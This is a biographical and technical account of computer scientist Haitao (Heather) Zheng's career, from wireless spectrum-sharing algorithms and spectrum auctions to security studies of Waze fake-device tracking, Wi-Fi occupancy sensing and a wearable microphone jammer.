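# Haitao (Heather) Zheng: a career from wireless networking to machine learning security

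## Education, posts and honours

Haitao Zheng, who goes by Heather, is the Neubauer Professor of Computer Science at the University of Chicago, where she directs the SAND Lab with Ben Y. Zhao. She became known for methods that let radios share frequencies, and now works on the security of machine learning, including tools that protect artists' images from AI training. Zhao co-wrote 60 of the 62 conference and workshop papers from 2011 to 2021 that Zheng lists in her curriculum vitae, and most also have several students as co-authors.

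### Radio spectrum and neural networks

Radio spectrum is the range of radio frequencies. Two transmitters that use the same frequency at the same time and place interfere with each other, so governments decide who may use each frequency. A regulator (in the United States, mainly the Federal Communications Commission) divides the spectrum into bands and licenses most of them to particular users, such as a broadcaster or a phone company, often for years and over a wide area. A few bands, including the ones Wi-Fi uses, are open to anyone whose equipment keeps to the technical limits. Licensing prevents interference but wastes capacity, because a licensed band generally stays closed to everyone else even where its holder isn't transmitting. Dynamic spectrum access is the alternative, in which devices share frequencies according to current use. It needs cognitive radios, whose software detects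 unused frequencies and chooses which to transmit on. Several radios may detect the same unused frequencies and then have to divide them.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts using example data. A network that recognises faces takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each person the network can name. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. During training, the computer runs a photograph through the network and compares the scores with the correct name to calculate the loss L, a number that is larger when the scores are worse. It then works out how L would change if each weight w increased slightly, and moves w a small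 step in the direction that reduces L by replacing it with w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After many passes over many photographs, the scores are usually right, even for photographs that were not used in training. Because the network learns from the examples, someone who can alter them can change how it behaves.

### Xi'an, Maryland and two industrial laboratories

Zheng entered Xi'an Jiaotong University in China in 1990, at 15, in a special class for gifted students. She states in a curriculum vitae from about 2006 that she graduated in 1995 with the highest honours, first in the electrical engineering department.

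She went on to the University of Maryland, College Park, where she earned a master's degree in 1998 and a doctorate in 1999, both in electrical and computer engineering. Zheng names K. J. Ray Liu as her adviser for both degrees. For her first three years she held a fellowship from the university's Institute for Systems Research, which chose three students a year from six departments. Her dissertation was about sending multimedia data over unreliable channels using unequal error protection, which protects important bits more heavily than others. This makes better use of a sender's limited power, because losing a bit that encodes the broad outline of a compressed picture may ruin it, while a viewer may not notice the loss of a bit that encodes fine texture.

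According to her curriculum vitae, Zheng next worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone equipment maker Lucent Technologies, from August 1999 to February 2004, and then at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing from March 2004 to July 2005. Short biographies tend to describe the two jobs together as "six years in industry".

At Bell Labs she worked on how a cellular network should divide its capacity among users: which phone a base station should serve next, when it should resend damaged data, and what several antennas at each end of a link could add. UC Santa Barbara's *Heather Zheng* lists her location as Murray Hill, New Jersey, while her curriculum vitae lists Crawford Hill. Crawford Hill is probably right, because the address in dblp's *Haitao Zheng 0003*, an entry in an online computer science bibliography, is Holmdel-Keyport Road in Holmdel, where the Crawford Hill laboratory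 stood.

The bibliography's editors list Zheng under two entries, one for Bell Labs and one for the University of Chicago, as if she were two people. A 2003 paper on internet traffic over wireless links, written with Harish Viswanathan, appears under the Bell Labs entry and in Zheng's own list of publications, so both entries are hers. A count of her papers from the Chicago entry alone will miss early work.

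The records also conflict over a Bell Labs prize. In the University of Maryland's *ECE Alumna Zheng Named to MIT’s TR 35* (2005), her old department wrote that she received the "Bell Labs President Gold Medal" as a student. UC Santa Barbara and Zheng's curricula vitae all date the Bell Laboratories President's Gold Award to 2002, three years after she graduated. These sources are not really independent, since the Santa Barbara profile presumably relies on information she supplied, but 2002 is still much more likely. The stated grounds for the award included "business impact", which would be a more natural reason to honour an employee than a graduate student. Maryland's notice also goes straight from her studies to Microsoft, omitting her four and a half years at Bell Labs, so its writer may well have assigned the prize to the wrong period. A week earlier, in the University of Maryland's *ISR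 alumna Haitao Zheng named to 'top 35 innovators under 35' list* (2005), the Institute for Systems Research had credited her with only one student honour, its outstanding graduate student award for 1998–99.

Zheng first led a research team in Beijing. She writes on her Santa Barbara web page that she started and led Nautilus, a Microsoft project on open spectrum systems, in which devices share frequencies without fixed assignments.

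### Santa Barbara and the move to Chicago

Zheng became an assistant professor of computer science at the University of California, Santa Barbara in 2005. She gives the month as August, while UC Santa Barbara's *Haitao (Heather) Zheng Named Top 35 Young Innovators* gives September. She became an associate professor in July 2009 and a full professor in July 2013.

At Santa Barbara she led the LINK Lab and, with Zhao, founded the SAND Lab. Her publication list includes joint papers with Zhao from 2006 onward, at first on spectrum assignment and wireless routing. By the 2010s their papers also covered social networks, fake accounts and data centres.

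On 1 July 2017 both moved to Chicago as Neubauer Professors, and the lab moved with them. Zheng also kept an adjunct post at Santa Barbara. The money for the professorships came from a $10.5 million gift made in 2016 by Joseph Neubauer, the chairman of the university's board of trustees, and his wife, Jeanette Lerman-Neubauer. According to the University of Chicago's *UChicago computer science faculty bring in new expertise*, two of the department's new arrivals took up named positions established by the gift.

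Zheng explained the move in the same announcement. She and Zhao saw data science as "one of the key future research directions that integrates many different discipline areas". Chicago had strong institutes across those disciplines, and its computer science department was growing; "we wanted to be part of that," she said. They also spoke of working with experts in business, law and medicine. A new employer's welcome article is unlikely to give a candid account of why someone left their previous job, and this one does not mention salary, for example.

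She did not mention the security of machine learning, though the lab was already turning to it. Ben Zhao's University of Chicago profile says he has concentrated on security and privacy in machine learning and mobile systems since 2016, the year before the move. The first paper on attacking neural networks in Zheng's list dates from August 2018. The move and the change of subject came close together, but this does not show that one caused the other.

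The lab's name changed as its work did. The S in SAND, which first stood for Systems, Algorithms, Networks and Data, now stands for "Security". The University of Chicago's *Professors Shan Lu and Heather Zheng Named ACM Distinguished Members*, about a 2019 award, still used "Systems", but the S had become "Security" by January 2023, when the university announced Zheng's next honour. On the university's data science site, Zheng's profile still has "Systems" while Zhao's has "Security".

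In her University of Chicago profile, Zheng writes that her research has "evolved and adapted" over more than twenty years towards high-impact problems, and that she prefers new ideas to incremental ones. She lists three current areas. The first is copyright protection and the detection of fake content from generative AI. The second is the security and privacy of deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. The third, which goes back to her radio work, is how the spread of cameras, microphones and radio sensors affects personal privacy.

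### Honours

Her main personal honours up to 2023, with the reason each body gave, are these:

- TR35, 2005. This was MIT Technology Review's annual list of 35 innovators under the age of 35, cut that year from 100 names. Liu, her former adviser, nominated her. In MIT Technology Review's *Haitao Zheng* the magazine praised algorithms she had created at Microsoft Research Asia, which let different devices "negotiate" over the available spectrum and divide it efficiently and fairly.
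- IEEE Fellow, class of 2015. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the main professional body in electrical engineering, elected her for contributions to dynamic spectrum access and cognitive radio networks.
- ACM Distinguished Member, 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery, the corresponding body for computing, named 62 people that year and honoured Zheng for outstanding scientific contributions to computing. Her curriculum vitae has the title as "Distinguished Scientist".
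- Distinguished Alumni Award, 2021. She was one of four recipients that year in the University of Maryland's *The Electrical and Computer Engineering Distinguished Alumni Award*, where the department prints names and employers but no reasons.
- ACM Fellow, class of 2022. The association announced the class of 57 in January 2023 and cited her work in wireless networking and mobile computing. Zheng's Chicago profile has "ACM Fellow (2023)", which is the year of the announcement; the class is 2022.

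Those of these bodies that named a field all cited wireless or mobile work, even the ACM, whose fellowship came after several years of papers on neural networks. When the university reported the fellowship, it mentioned her lab's protections against facial recognition, but only as a description of her recent work. Prizes for the newer work came later, chiefly for the tools that protect artists. TEDxChicago's *Dr. Heather Zheng* lists these prizes.

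Zheng also received several smaller honours while at Santa Barbara. In its March/April 2006 issue, MIT Technology Review featured her research in its annual selection of ten emerging technologies, as her department reported in *Professor Heather Zheng’s research featured in MIT Tech Review’s Top*. She received a Regents Junior Faculty Fellowship from the University of California in 2007 and Google's Faculty Research Award in 2012, 2014 and 2016.

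### Professional service and students

Zheng co-chaired the programme committees of DySPAN, the IEEE symposium on dynamic spectrum access, in 2011 and MobiCom, the ACM's conference on mobile computing and networking, in 2015. These committees of researchers choose the papers for conferences, which publish much of the important work in computer science. She joined MobiCom's steering committee in 2017 and was general co-chair of HotNets, a workshop on new ideas in networking, in 2020.

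Zheng was an associate editor of IEEE Transactions on Mobile Computing from 2008 to 2013 and then of Transactions on Networking until 2017, and she later joined the latter's steering committee. From 2019 she chaired Research Highlights for SIGMOBILE, the ACM's group for mobile computing. This service, like her honours, is nearly all in networking and mobile systems. Outside research, she has sat on the board of the University of Chicago's Laboratory School.

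Several of her doctoral students now hold faculty posts. Xia Zhou earned her doctorate at Santa Barbara in 2013, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Zheng as her only adviser. She and Zheng wrote papers on spectrum auctions in 2009 and 2010 with no other co-authors. Zhou taught at Dartmouth College before moving in 2022 to Columbia University, where she is an associate professor and runs a mobile computing laboratory. In 2019 she received the Presidential Early Career Award, a United States government prize for young scientists.

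Zheng and Zhao jointly advised their best-known Chicago students, including Emily Wenger, who finished her doctorate in 2023. In the University of Chicago's *Alumni Spotlight*, Wenger named them as the biggest influence on her time there and thanked them for the "countless hours they poured into my development". She worked at Meta for a time and is now the Cue Family Assistant Professor at Duke University, according to the university's page *Emily Wenger*.

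Shawn Shan wrote the algorithm behind Glaze, one of the lab's tools for artists. Dartmouth's *Shawn Shan* lists him as an assistant professor of computer science. In 2024 he made MIT Technology Review's list of innovators under 35. The magazine's *Shawn Shan* notes that both his advisers had made the list before him, Zheng in 2005 and Zhao in 2006.

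## Wireless research: theory, simulation and prototypes

### Images over noisy channels

Zheng's doctoral research began with a problem in sending compressed pictures over noisy channels. Many systems, including ADSL (broadband over telephone lines), split a channel into narrow subchannels and send data over all of them at once. Some subchannels are much noisier than others. The usual methods of the 1990s adjusted the power and data rate of each subchannel until all had the same error rate. That suits a file in which every bit matters equally, but the broad outline of a compressed picture needs more protection than its fine texture.

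Zheng and Liu (1998), in *Subband Coded Image Transmitting over Noisy Channels Using Multicarrier Modulation*, left some subchannels noisier than others and used the difference to protect the more important parts of an image. Their method splits the image into subbands, from coarse outline to fine texture, and gives each a weight W, which measures the damage from a single wrong bit. It sends the subband with the largest weight over the quietest subchannels, the next over the next quietest, and so on. It then divides the transmitter's power to minimize the sum of P × W over all the subbands, where P is a subband's error rate. Finally, it lowers the data rate one bit at a time for as long as the total damage keeps falling. The drawback is delay, since the receiver doesn't have every subband until the transmission ends.

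They simulated this with "Lena", a photograph engineers often used for such tests. On a channel with 256 unevenly noisy subchannels, the received picture was 5 to 10 decibels better than with a method that equalised errors, so its squared error was between a third and a tenth as large. The report's conclusion gives 10 to 15 decibels without explaining the discrepancy. The lower range is safer to cite because Zheng and Liu state the power levels for it. Where all the subchannels were equally noisy, the gain was smaller, for example 2.83 decibels over the closest competing method at one setting. The simulations also left out error-correcting codes, which a real system could add, so the advantage in practice might well be smaller.

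In *Robust image and video transmission over spectrally shaped channels using multicarrier modulation*, Zheng and Liu (1999) extended the approach to video and variable-length codes. They reported a significant improvement over existing methods, especially on the uneven channels common in ADSL.

At Bell Labs, Zheng applied the same concern to wireless links. The publications on UC Santa Barbara's *CLEAREAD* page include work with Jill Boyce on improving UDP, an internet protocol that sends packets without checking that they arrive, for video whose last link is wireless. With Dragan Samardzija, she studied sending video over several antennas. Zheng also lists work on BLAST, a Bell Labs technique that uses several antennas to send separate streams of data at once, and on the interaction between a network's scheduling and TCP, a protocol that does check for arrival. In each case, a network must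 divide limited power, bandwidth or time among uses of unequal value. She next studied the same problem among devices competing for channels.

### Nautilus and the interference graph

Nautilus, the project that Zheng led at Microsoft Research Asia, was about unused licensed spectrum. Estimates of how much was unused varied widely. UC Santa Barbara's *Nautilus* page cites DARPA, the American military research agency, for a figure of 6 to 10% utilisation in some areas. In UC Santa Barbara's *Wireless Unjammed*, a 2006 magazine article, Zheng made the much more modest claim that up to 70% of assigned spectrum may be idle at certain places and times. IEEE Spectrum's *Radios Get Smart*, from about 2007, gives one estimate of under 14% in use at any moment and another of under 5%. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but any of them would leave room for a second set of users.

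Engineers call the licence holders primary users. Secondary users have no licence and may transmit only where they don't interfere with a primary user or have leased the right to. They also need a way to divide the free channels among themselves.

Zheng and Peng (2005), in *Collaboration and Fairness in Opportunistic Spectrum Access*, treated this as a graph-colouring problem. (Chunyi Peng was then at Tsinghua University in Beijing.) Each device is a point and each channel is a colour. If two devices would interfere on a channel, a line of that channel's colour joins them. Each channel needs its own lines because range varies between channels. Two neighbours may interfere over Wi-Fi but not over ultra-wideband, which has a much shorter range. A device may take any number of colours, but two devices joined by a line of a given colour can't both take that colour.

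Many assignments satisfy that condition, so the network needs a goal. Write T for the total bandwidth that a device gets from its channels. Zheng and Peng considered three goals:

- make the sum of all the Ts as large as possible;
- make the smallest T as large as possible;
- make the sum of the logarithms of the Ts as large as possible, which engineers call proportional fairness. A logarithm rises steeply near zero, so an extra channel counts for more when it goes to a device that has few.

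These can lead to very different results. Suppose one device interferes with five others, which don't interfere with one another, and there are five equally good channels. The largest total comes from giving all five channels to each outer device and none to the middle one, for 25 uses. Doing the best for the worst-off device means giving the middle device 2 channels and the others 3 each, which lowers the total to 17. Proportional fairness gives the middle device 1 channel and the others 4 each, for a total of 21. Which of these is right depends on what the network is for.

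Peng, Zheng and Zhao showed in *Utilization and Fairness in Spectrum Assignment for Opportunistic Spectrum Access* (2006) that finding the best assignment is NP-hard, even with a fixed goal. An efficient algorithm for every case would also provide efficient algorithms for many other problems for which none is known. Zheng and Peng therefore used greedy rules, which assign one channel at a time and never revise earlier assignments.

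Their cooperative rule for the first goal gives each device a score of b/(D + 1) for each channel it could use, where b is the bandwidth the device would gain and D is the number of neighbours that would lose the channel as a result. The algorithm assigns the channel with the highest score in the network to that device, removes it from the neighbours' lists, recalculates the scores and repeats. A selfish version ranks devices by b alone. For the second goal, the device with the least bandwidth so far goes next.

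The division by D + 1 matters even when every device starts with the same number of neighbours. In a ring of six devices, numbered 1 to 6 in order, each device interferes with the two beside it. If device 1 takes a channel, devices 2 and 6 can't use it. Devices 3 and 5 then each have one neighbour that could still lose the channel, while device 4 has two. The cooperative rule therefore picks 3 and 5, so three devices share the channel. A selfish rule may pick 4, which blocks 3 and 5 and leaves only two devices using the channel.

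Zheng and Peng compared cooperative with selfish rules in simulation. With every channel open to every device, the cooperative rules gained this much:

| Simulated network | Total bandwidth | Bandwidth of worst-off device |
|---|---|---|
| Six devices, one with far more neighbours than the rest | 25% | 50% |
| Six devices, two neighbours each | 11% | 13% |
| Twenty devices placed at random | 15% | 12% |

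The "as much as 50%" in the paper's abstract is the best case, from a six-device network that Zheng and Peng chose as an extreme. When they made some channels unavailable at random, as primary users would, total bandwidth rose by 6 to 10%, and the worst-off device gained 20 to 34%. On the small networks with every channel open, they could also check every possible assignment by computer, and the cooperative rules came very close to the best one. All of these results assume stationary devices and no noise.

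In the longer 2006 paper, Peng and colleagues reported that throughput rose as much as twelvefold. Presumably they were comparing against a much cruder way of assigning channels, so that figure isn't comparable with the 50%. They also found that devices using local information did about as well in simulation as a central server with complete information, which is a more useful result for a network without a controller.

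### Device rules and local bargaining

Without a server, devices following the cooperative rule have to broadcast their scores, wait for the winner and update their lists. In the worst case this takes as many rounds as there are channels, and the messages take up bandwidth that the devices are trying to save. UC Santa Barbara lists two 2005 papers by Zheng and Lili Cao, a doctoral student in her group, that deal with this overhead in different ways.

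"Device Centric Spectrum Management" describes how devices can share spectrum without exchanging messages. According to UC Santa Barbara, each device observes its neighbours and follows a set of rules. It takes idle channels first, and if it needs more, it takes channels from devices that have more than they need. The rules steer it towards the channels with the fewest competitors.

The other paper, "Distributed Spectrum Allocation via Local Bargaining", keeps some communication but confines it to small groups. In *On the Efficiency and Complexity of Distributed Spectrum Allocation* (2008), Cao and Zheng analysed an approach of this kind, in which devices form groups and each group adjusts its own assignments to approximate the best one for the network. A local change then doesn't require the whole network to redo its assignments. In *Traffic-Aware Dynamic Spectrum Access* (2008), Yang, Cao,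 Zheng and colleagues proposed local adjustments for Wi-Fi access points whose traffic varies.

Bargaining between neighbours limits how small a device's share of channels can be. Suppose that a device can use 12 equally good channels, has 3 neighbours and holds only 2 channels. If any of the other 10 were idle nearby, the device could take it, so the neighbours must be using all 10. At least one of them must then have 4 or more, and the device can bargain with that neighbour. The same is true whenever the device holds fewer than 3 channels, which is 12 divided by 4, the number of neighbours plus one.

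If all devices can use the same 12 channels, every device can have its minimum at the same time. One way to do this is to serve the devices with the most neighbours first and give each exactly its minimum. When a device with 3 neighbours has its turn, any neighbour already served has at least 3 neighbours of its own, so it has taken at most 3 channels. Together the neighbours have taken at most 9, which leaves the device its minimum of 3. A device may get far more if its neighbours are far enough apart to reuse one another's channels. The argument proves that such a division exists, but not that every bargaining procedure will find it.

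When MIT Technology Review named cognitive radio an emerging technology in 2006, the evidence for Zheng's device rules came from simulations. That autumn, according to UC Santa Barbara, she was setting up a test bed for 20 to 30 users. She expected to have it running "probably in a few months" and hoped to extend it to students across the campus. Such a trial can expose problems that a simulation leaves out, such as those caused by people walking around with their laptops.

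### A spectrum auction that rewards honest bids

Bargaining works if devices follow the rules in their software, but a business that wants spectrum has a motive to cheat. One answer is to charge for the spectrum. In *eBay in the Sky* (2008), Zhou, Gandhi, Zheng and the computer scientist Subhash Suri designed an auction called VERITAS for this purpose. It is meant for small, local, short-term sales, in which owners of idle spectrum earn money by leasing it out, whereas government auctions sell long leases over whole regions to a few large companies and can take years.

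Spectrum sales can be fast only if bidders don't spend time guessing what others will bid. An auction is truthful if no bidder can do better than by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. This is easy to achieve for a single painting. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it does. Spectrum is harder because bidders who are far enough apart can all win the same channel.

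Zhou and colleagues show the problem with a small example. Four bidders, A, B, C and D, stand in a row, and each interferes only with the bidders next to it. There are two channels, and a channel is worth 5 to A, 4 to B, 1 to C and 2 to D. The auctioneer goes from the highest bid to the lowest, gives each bidder the first channel that its neighbours aren't using, and charges each winner the highest bid among its losing neighbours. If everyone bids honestly, A gets channel 1, B gets channel 2 and D gets channel 1. C gets nothing because its neighbours are using both channels. If C bids 3 instead, it moves ahead of D and takes channel 1, and D takes channel 2. Everyone then wins, so C has no losing neighbour and pays nothing for a channel it wouldn't have won with an honest bid.

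VERITAS allocates channels in the same greedy order but sets prices differently. To price C's channel, the algorithm reruns the auction without C and finds C's critical neighbour, the one whose win would use up the last channel open to C. If C bids more than this neighbour, it wins and pays the neighbour's bid; if it bids less, it loses. In the example, the critical neighbour is D, so to win, C would have to pay 2 for a channel worth 1 to it, and it does better to bid its true value and lose.

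Zhou and colleagues prove that this works for any set of bids and any pattern of interference between pairs, which simulations could not establish. The proof assumes that bidders don't collude, that all channels are equally good, and that any two bidders either interfere or don't. The allocation can still be imperfect when everyone bids honestly. In the example, C gets no channel, although two channels are enough for all four bidders.

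Finding the best allocation would take too long in a large auction, and the standard truthful design, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, stops being truthful when a faster greedy method is used instead. A simpler design, which divides the map into squares and lets each use only a quarter of the channels, is truthful but very wasteful. In simulations, VERITAS improved spectrum use by up to 200% over conventional truthful designs, but those are easy to beat. It's more impressive that VERITAS performed about as well as the best-known greedy methods that don't ensure honest bidding.

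Revenue in VERITAS first rises with the number of winners and then falls, because winners pay prices set by the bids of rivals they exclude, and few such rivals remain when nearly everyone wins. The auctioneer can therefore earn more by holding channels back, but this leaves spectrum idle, which the market was supposed to prevent.

### From the models to regulators

The rules and the auction both start from a graph that correctly shows who interferes with whom. Zheng and Peng assume that devices can already detect which channels are free. But William Webb, head of research and development at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, told IEEE Spectrum that Ofcom was suspicious of cognitive radio because of the "hidden-terminal problem". A building may stand between a cognitive radio and a phone that is using the same frequency. The radio doesn't detect the phone, so it transmits and interferes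 with it. The graph is then missing a line, and proofs based on it don't rule out this interference.

Ofcom concluded that cognitive radios should not use licensed spectrum without the licence holder's consent. It planned to let holders transfer some of their rights to others. An auction such as VERITAS fits that policy better than opportunistic sharing does, because the holder has chosen to sell.

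American regulators were more welcoming, but the first standard in preparation, IEEE 802.22, gave devices little autonomy. It was intended for broadband over unused television channels in sparsely populated areas. Terminals would report what they detected to a base station and could transmit only with its permission. This was still dynamic spectrum access, but it kept the central control that Zheng's device rules were meant to make unnecessary.

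Short-term auctions took longer to catch on. Eight years after VERITAS, Rathinakumar and Marina (2016) proposed another truthful design in *GAVEL*, and still wrote that such auctions "can pave the way" for future dynamic sharing of licensed bands. Sharing also requires a way to catch devices that break the rules, and Zheng worked on this in a project that used crowdsourcing to monitor spectrum, with first results in 2014.

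### 60 GHz links

Networks can share crowded frequencies or move to emptier ones. By the mid-2010s Zheng was working on wireless links inside data centres and on outdoor links at 60 GHz, where the wavelength is only 5 millimetres. Such frequencies offer a lot of bandwidth, but walls and trees easily block the signal, and even the air weakens it.

Zheng's outdoor project, funded by the National Science Foundation and Google, set out to build picocells, base stations that each cover a small area. Its first results appeared at the MobiCom conference in 2014. The project aimed to give cellular users 1,000 times more bandwidth. A prototype is the right way to test that aim because it is uncertain how far a signal will travel down a real street, and an interference graph is built on an assumed answer. The prototype's results may not apply to streets and equipment unlike those in the trial. Radio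 signals also bounce off people, and Zheng later studied the privacy risks of what Wi-Fi signals reveal about them.

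## Security research: studies of live systems and experiments on neural networks

### Fake accounts

VERITAS, the spectrum auction, guards against bidders who lie about what a channel is worth to them. Websites and apps also face deception, because one person can pretend to be thousands. These fake identities, which researchers call Sybil accounts, can outvote real users wherever a service relies on what its users report. A restaurant owner, for example, can use them to post bad reviews of a competitor on Yelp.

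Zheng and Zhao's group published two papers in 2013 on detecting Sybil, or fake, accounts. "Social Turing Tests" was about crowdsourcing, with people judging which accounts are fake. "You Are How You Click" used clickstreams, the records of what each user clicks on. Both approaches rely on fake accounts looking or behaving differently from real ones, and a patient attacker can reduce the difference. The group's later study of a navigation app led to a test that is harder to cheat, which checks whether an account's phone has ever been physically near anyone else's.

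### Ghost riders on Waze

Waze estimates traffic speeds from the positions of its users' phones. Drivers can also report accidents or police and see one another on the map. The app had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. Its server had no reliable way to check that a report came from a real phone in a real car. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, presented at the MobiSys conference in 2016, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) showed how much an attacker could do as a result.

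Earlier researchers had fooled Waze with emulators, programs that imitate an entire phone, but a laptop can run only about ten of those. The Santa Barbara group instead wrote a short script that sent the same messages to Waze as the app. To learn what those messages contained, they set one of their own phones to trust a computer they controlled, routed its traffic through that computer, and read the messages in plain text. A single server could run 1,000 of these scripted "ghost riders" with 2% of its processing power.

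On an empty road, one ghost rider driving slowly was enough to create a traffic jam on the map. Where real drivers are passing at normal speed, the attacker has to outvote them. Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast ghost riders down the same road and inferred how Waze combined their speeds:

displayed speed = (M × cars in larger group + A × cars in smaller group) ÷ all cars

Here M is the speed of the larger group and A is the average speed of all the cars. Suppose three ghost riders travel along a highway at 10 mph while one real driver passes at 30. The average is 15 mph, but Waze would show (10 × 3 + 15 × 1) ÷ 4, or about 11 mph. The formula gives the larger group more weight than a plain average would, which helps an attacker who can add cars for almost nothing. In one test, three slow ghost riders kept a jam on the map for 50 minutes despite two fast ones. Waze reroutes drivers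 around a fake jam if the detour looks quicker. The fake jams didn't spread to Google Maps, but fake accidents did, about two minutes later.

The more serious problem was stalking. A ghost rider could query the server for the users in any rectangle on the map, even one far from the location it reported. The server returned up to 20 of them, chosen at random, with their coordinates and the time, to the second, when each had created an account. An attacker could use that time to recognize the same user from one day to the next. The limit of 20 gave little protection, because an attacker could repeat the query. If an area has 1,000 users, each response has a 2% chance of including the target. The chance of missing the target every time is about 13% after 100 queries and under 2% after 200.

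Wang and colleagues tested this on one of their own phones and on a virtual car. Twenty ghost riders followed the virtual car and captured 16 of the 18 positions it sent during a 35-minute trip through downtown Los Angeles, and 19 of 20 during a 40-minute highway trip. In April 2016 the reporter Kashmir Hill let the group track her for three days in Las Vegas and San Francisco, as she described in her Splinter article *If you use Waze, hackers can stalk you*. The group knew where she was staying and caught three of her journeys, including a bus ride to work, but lost her when she took the subway.

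An experiment on a live service can harm people who never agreed to take part. The university's ethics board approved the group's tests, which simulated traffic jams on remote roads in the small hours. The group scanned for other Waze users during the tests and stopped two of them when real drivers came near. The scans couldn't detect anyone using Waze's invisible mode, so the claim that the tests affected no one is very likely true but not certain.

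#### The proposed defence

Wang and colleagues proposed that Waze keep a record of which phones have been near each other. When two cars are close, the server has one phone broadcast a random string as the name of a Wi-Fi network, and the other phone proves that it is nearby by sending the string back to the server. Each successful check adds a link between the two accounts. Ghost riders can create any number of links among themselves, but linking to a real driver requires a physical phone near that driver.

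The server then runs SybilRank, an existing algorithm that takes short random walks along the links, starting from a few trusted points such as a café's Wi-Fi. Few links lead from real drivers to ghost riders, so the walks seldom reach the ghost riders, and SybilRank gives them low scores.

The group tested the Wi-Fi exchange in moving cars. At about 65 mph, it worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. They tested the rest only in simulation, with 10,000 drivers and 1,000 ghost riders, because they had no suitable data on how real drivers meet. When the attacker used one real phone to make contact with other drivers, a ghost rider ranked below a randomly chosen real driver more than 98% of the time. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to reduce that to 50%.

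The figure fell to 90% for a group of 20 ghost riders, the number that followed the car through Los Angeles. So the defence makes large groups of ghost riders expensive, but it is weaker against a lone stalker.

#### What Waze and Google did

The group told Google and Waze about the flaw in November 2014. Waze first stopped the app from sending positions while it ran in the background. Later slides by Wang, Wang and colleagues, *Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, date this to October 2015, while Hill dates it to January 2016. The paper describes similar changes in a version released in April 2016, so Waze may have introduced them in stages. Waze said the purpose was to save energy. The group estimated that the April version cut the location data available on a typical user to about a tenth.

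Waze responded faster to Hill's article. According to Splinter's *Waze comes up with a fix for hack*, the company announced new safeguards within a day or so and argued that Hill had made the group's job much easier by giving them her username and location. Waze also said that the positions on its map were "minutes old", according to Mobile World Live, and that nobody had breached its servers, according to KRMG. These were weak defences, because the attack didn't require a breach and a stalker often knows where the victim lives.

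The safeguards didn't work either. Waze had disguised the app's messages, but Bolun Wang, one of the graduate students, decoded them within a day, and the group tracked Hill again in May. Hiding nicknames had made no difference because the group had always identified people by their account creation times, according to Splinter's *The trick that let hackers keep tracking Waze users*. Waze then scrambled those times as well.

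Hill concluded that people could now use the app without fear of being followed. In its slides, the group lists the same fix but reports that it could still track Waze users, though with much less information. An attacker could, for instance, wait near a victim's home for a car to appear. The slides are the better source because the group ran the tests.

Wang and colleagues also built scripted clients for Foursquare, Uber, Tinder and Yik Yak, and all four accepted false locations. This suggests the weakness was common in apps of the time, though the group studied only Waze in depth.

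### Detecting movement through walls

Waze users had chosen to share their positions, but the target in *Et Tu Alexa?* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) need not even carry a phone. The work applied Zheng's knowledge of radio to a security problem. The group, by then split between Santa Barbara and Chicago, presented this research at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2020.

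A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver along many paths, some direct and some reflected from walls and furniture. Someone moving near the transmitter blocks and changes some of those paths, so the received strength fluctuates. An attacker's phone can measure this without decrypting anything. Wi-Fi splits its signal across many narrow frequencies. The phone calculates the standard deviation of the strength of each one over about five seconds, then averages the results over the more reliable frequencies. A high average means someone is probably moving near the transmitter.

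The attacker first has to know which room each device is in. The attacker walks past the building with a phone, measuring signal strength from many positions, and software estimates each transmitter's location. With four rounds of measurements, the software chose the right room 92.6% of the time. The attacker then leaves a phone outside, perhaps behind a plant.

Zhu and colleagues tried this at 11 offices and apartments with 31 ordinary devices, including cameras, smart plugs and voice assistants. They collected more than 41 hours of readings, with people present for 7.8 of those hours. With one device in a room, the complete attack detected 80.6% of occupied periods, and 3.6% of its reports of occupancy were wrong. With four devices, it detected 99.7% of occupied periods, but about 11% of its reports of occupancy were wrong. The best earlier passive method, which requires the exact location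 of each transmitter, detected 46% with four devices.

The attack can't identify a person or tell what they are doing, and it may mistake a cat or dog for a person. Thick concrete walls stop it. It also works less well with devices that transmit rarely. With a single device sending one packet a second, the attack detected about 69% of the occupied periods, even when the attacker knew which room the device was in.

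As a defence, the group had the Wi-Fi router send fake packets that appeared to come from each device, at varying power. With 30% extra traffic, detection fell to 47.5% and about half of the attacker's reports were wrong, making them nearly useless to a burglar. But if the attacker already knew which room each device was in, detection fell only to 78.8%. A large array of antennas could also separate the real packets from the fake ones, although it would be hard to conceal.

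### The Bracelet of Silence

The microphone project began with an argument about an Amazon Echo that Zhao had bought. "I don't want that in the office. Please unplug it," Zheng recalled telling him, in a New York Times interview quoted in *Bracelet-Like Jammer Blocks Smart Speakers, Other Microphones with Ultrasonic Noise*. Their lab worked on the project with Pedro Lopes's lab at Chicago. According to UChicago CS, the name "Bracelet of Silence" came from the Times reporter, Kashmir Hill.

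Ultrasound is too high for people to hear, but it can drown out speech in a recording. A microphone's amplifier distorts very high frequencies, and the distortion creates new, lower ones. Two tones at 24 and 25 kilohertz, for example, can produce one at 1 kilohertz, which is within the range of speech. Other researchers had already built jammers on this principle, and the group's *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) examines how well these jammers work.

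Users had to point existing jammers at the microphone, which is impossible if the microphone is hidden. The jammers also had blind spots, where the waves from several ultrasonic speakers cancel out. In *Wearable Microphone Jamming*, a paper for the CHI conference in April 2020, Chen, Li and colleagues dealt with both problems by putting 23 small speakers around a bracelet. The ring covers all sides, and the wearer's ordinary gestures keep moving the blind spots, so a microphone doesn't stay in one for long. The prototype weighed 135 grams and could run for about four hours.

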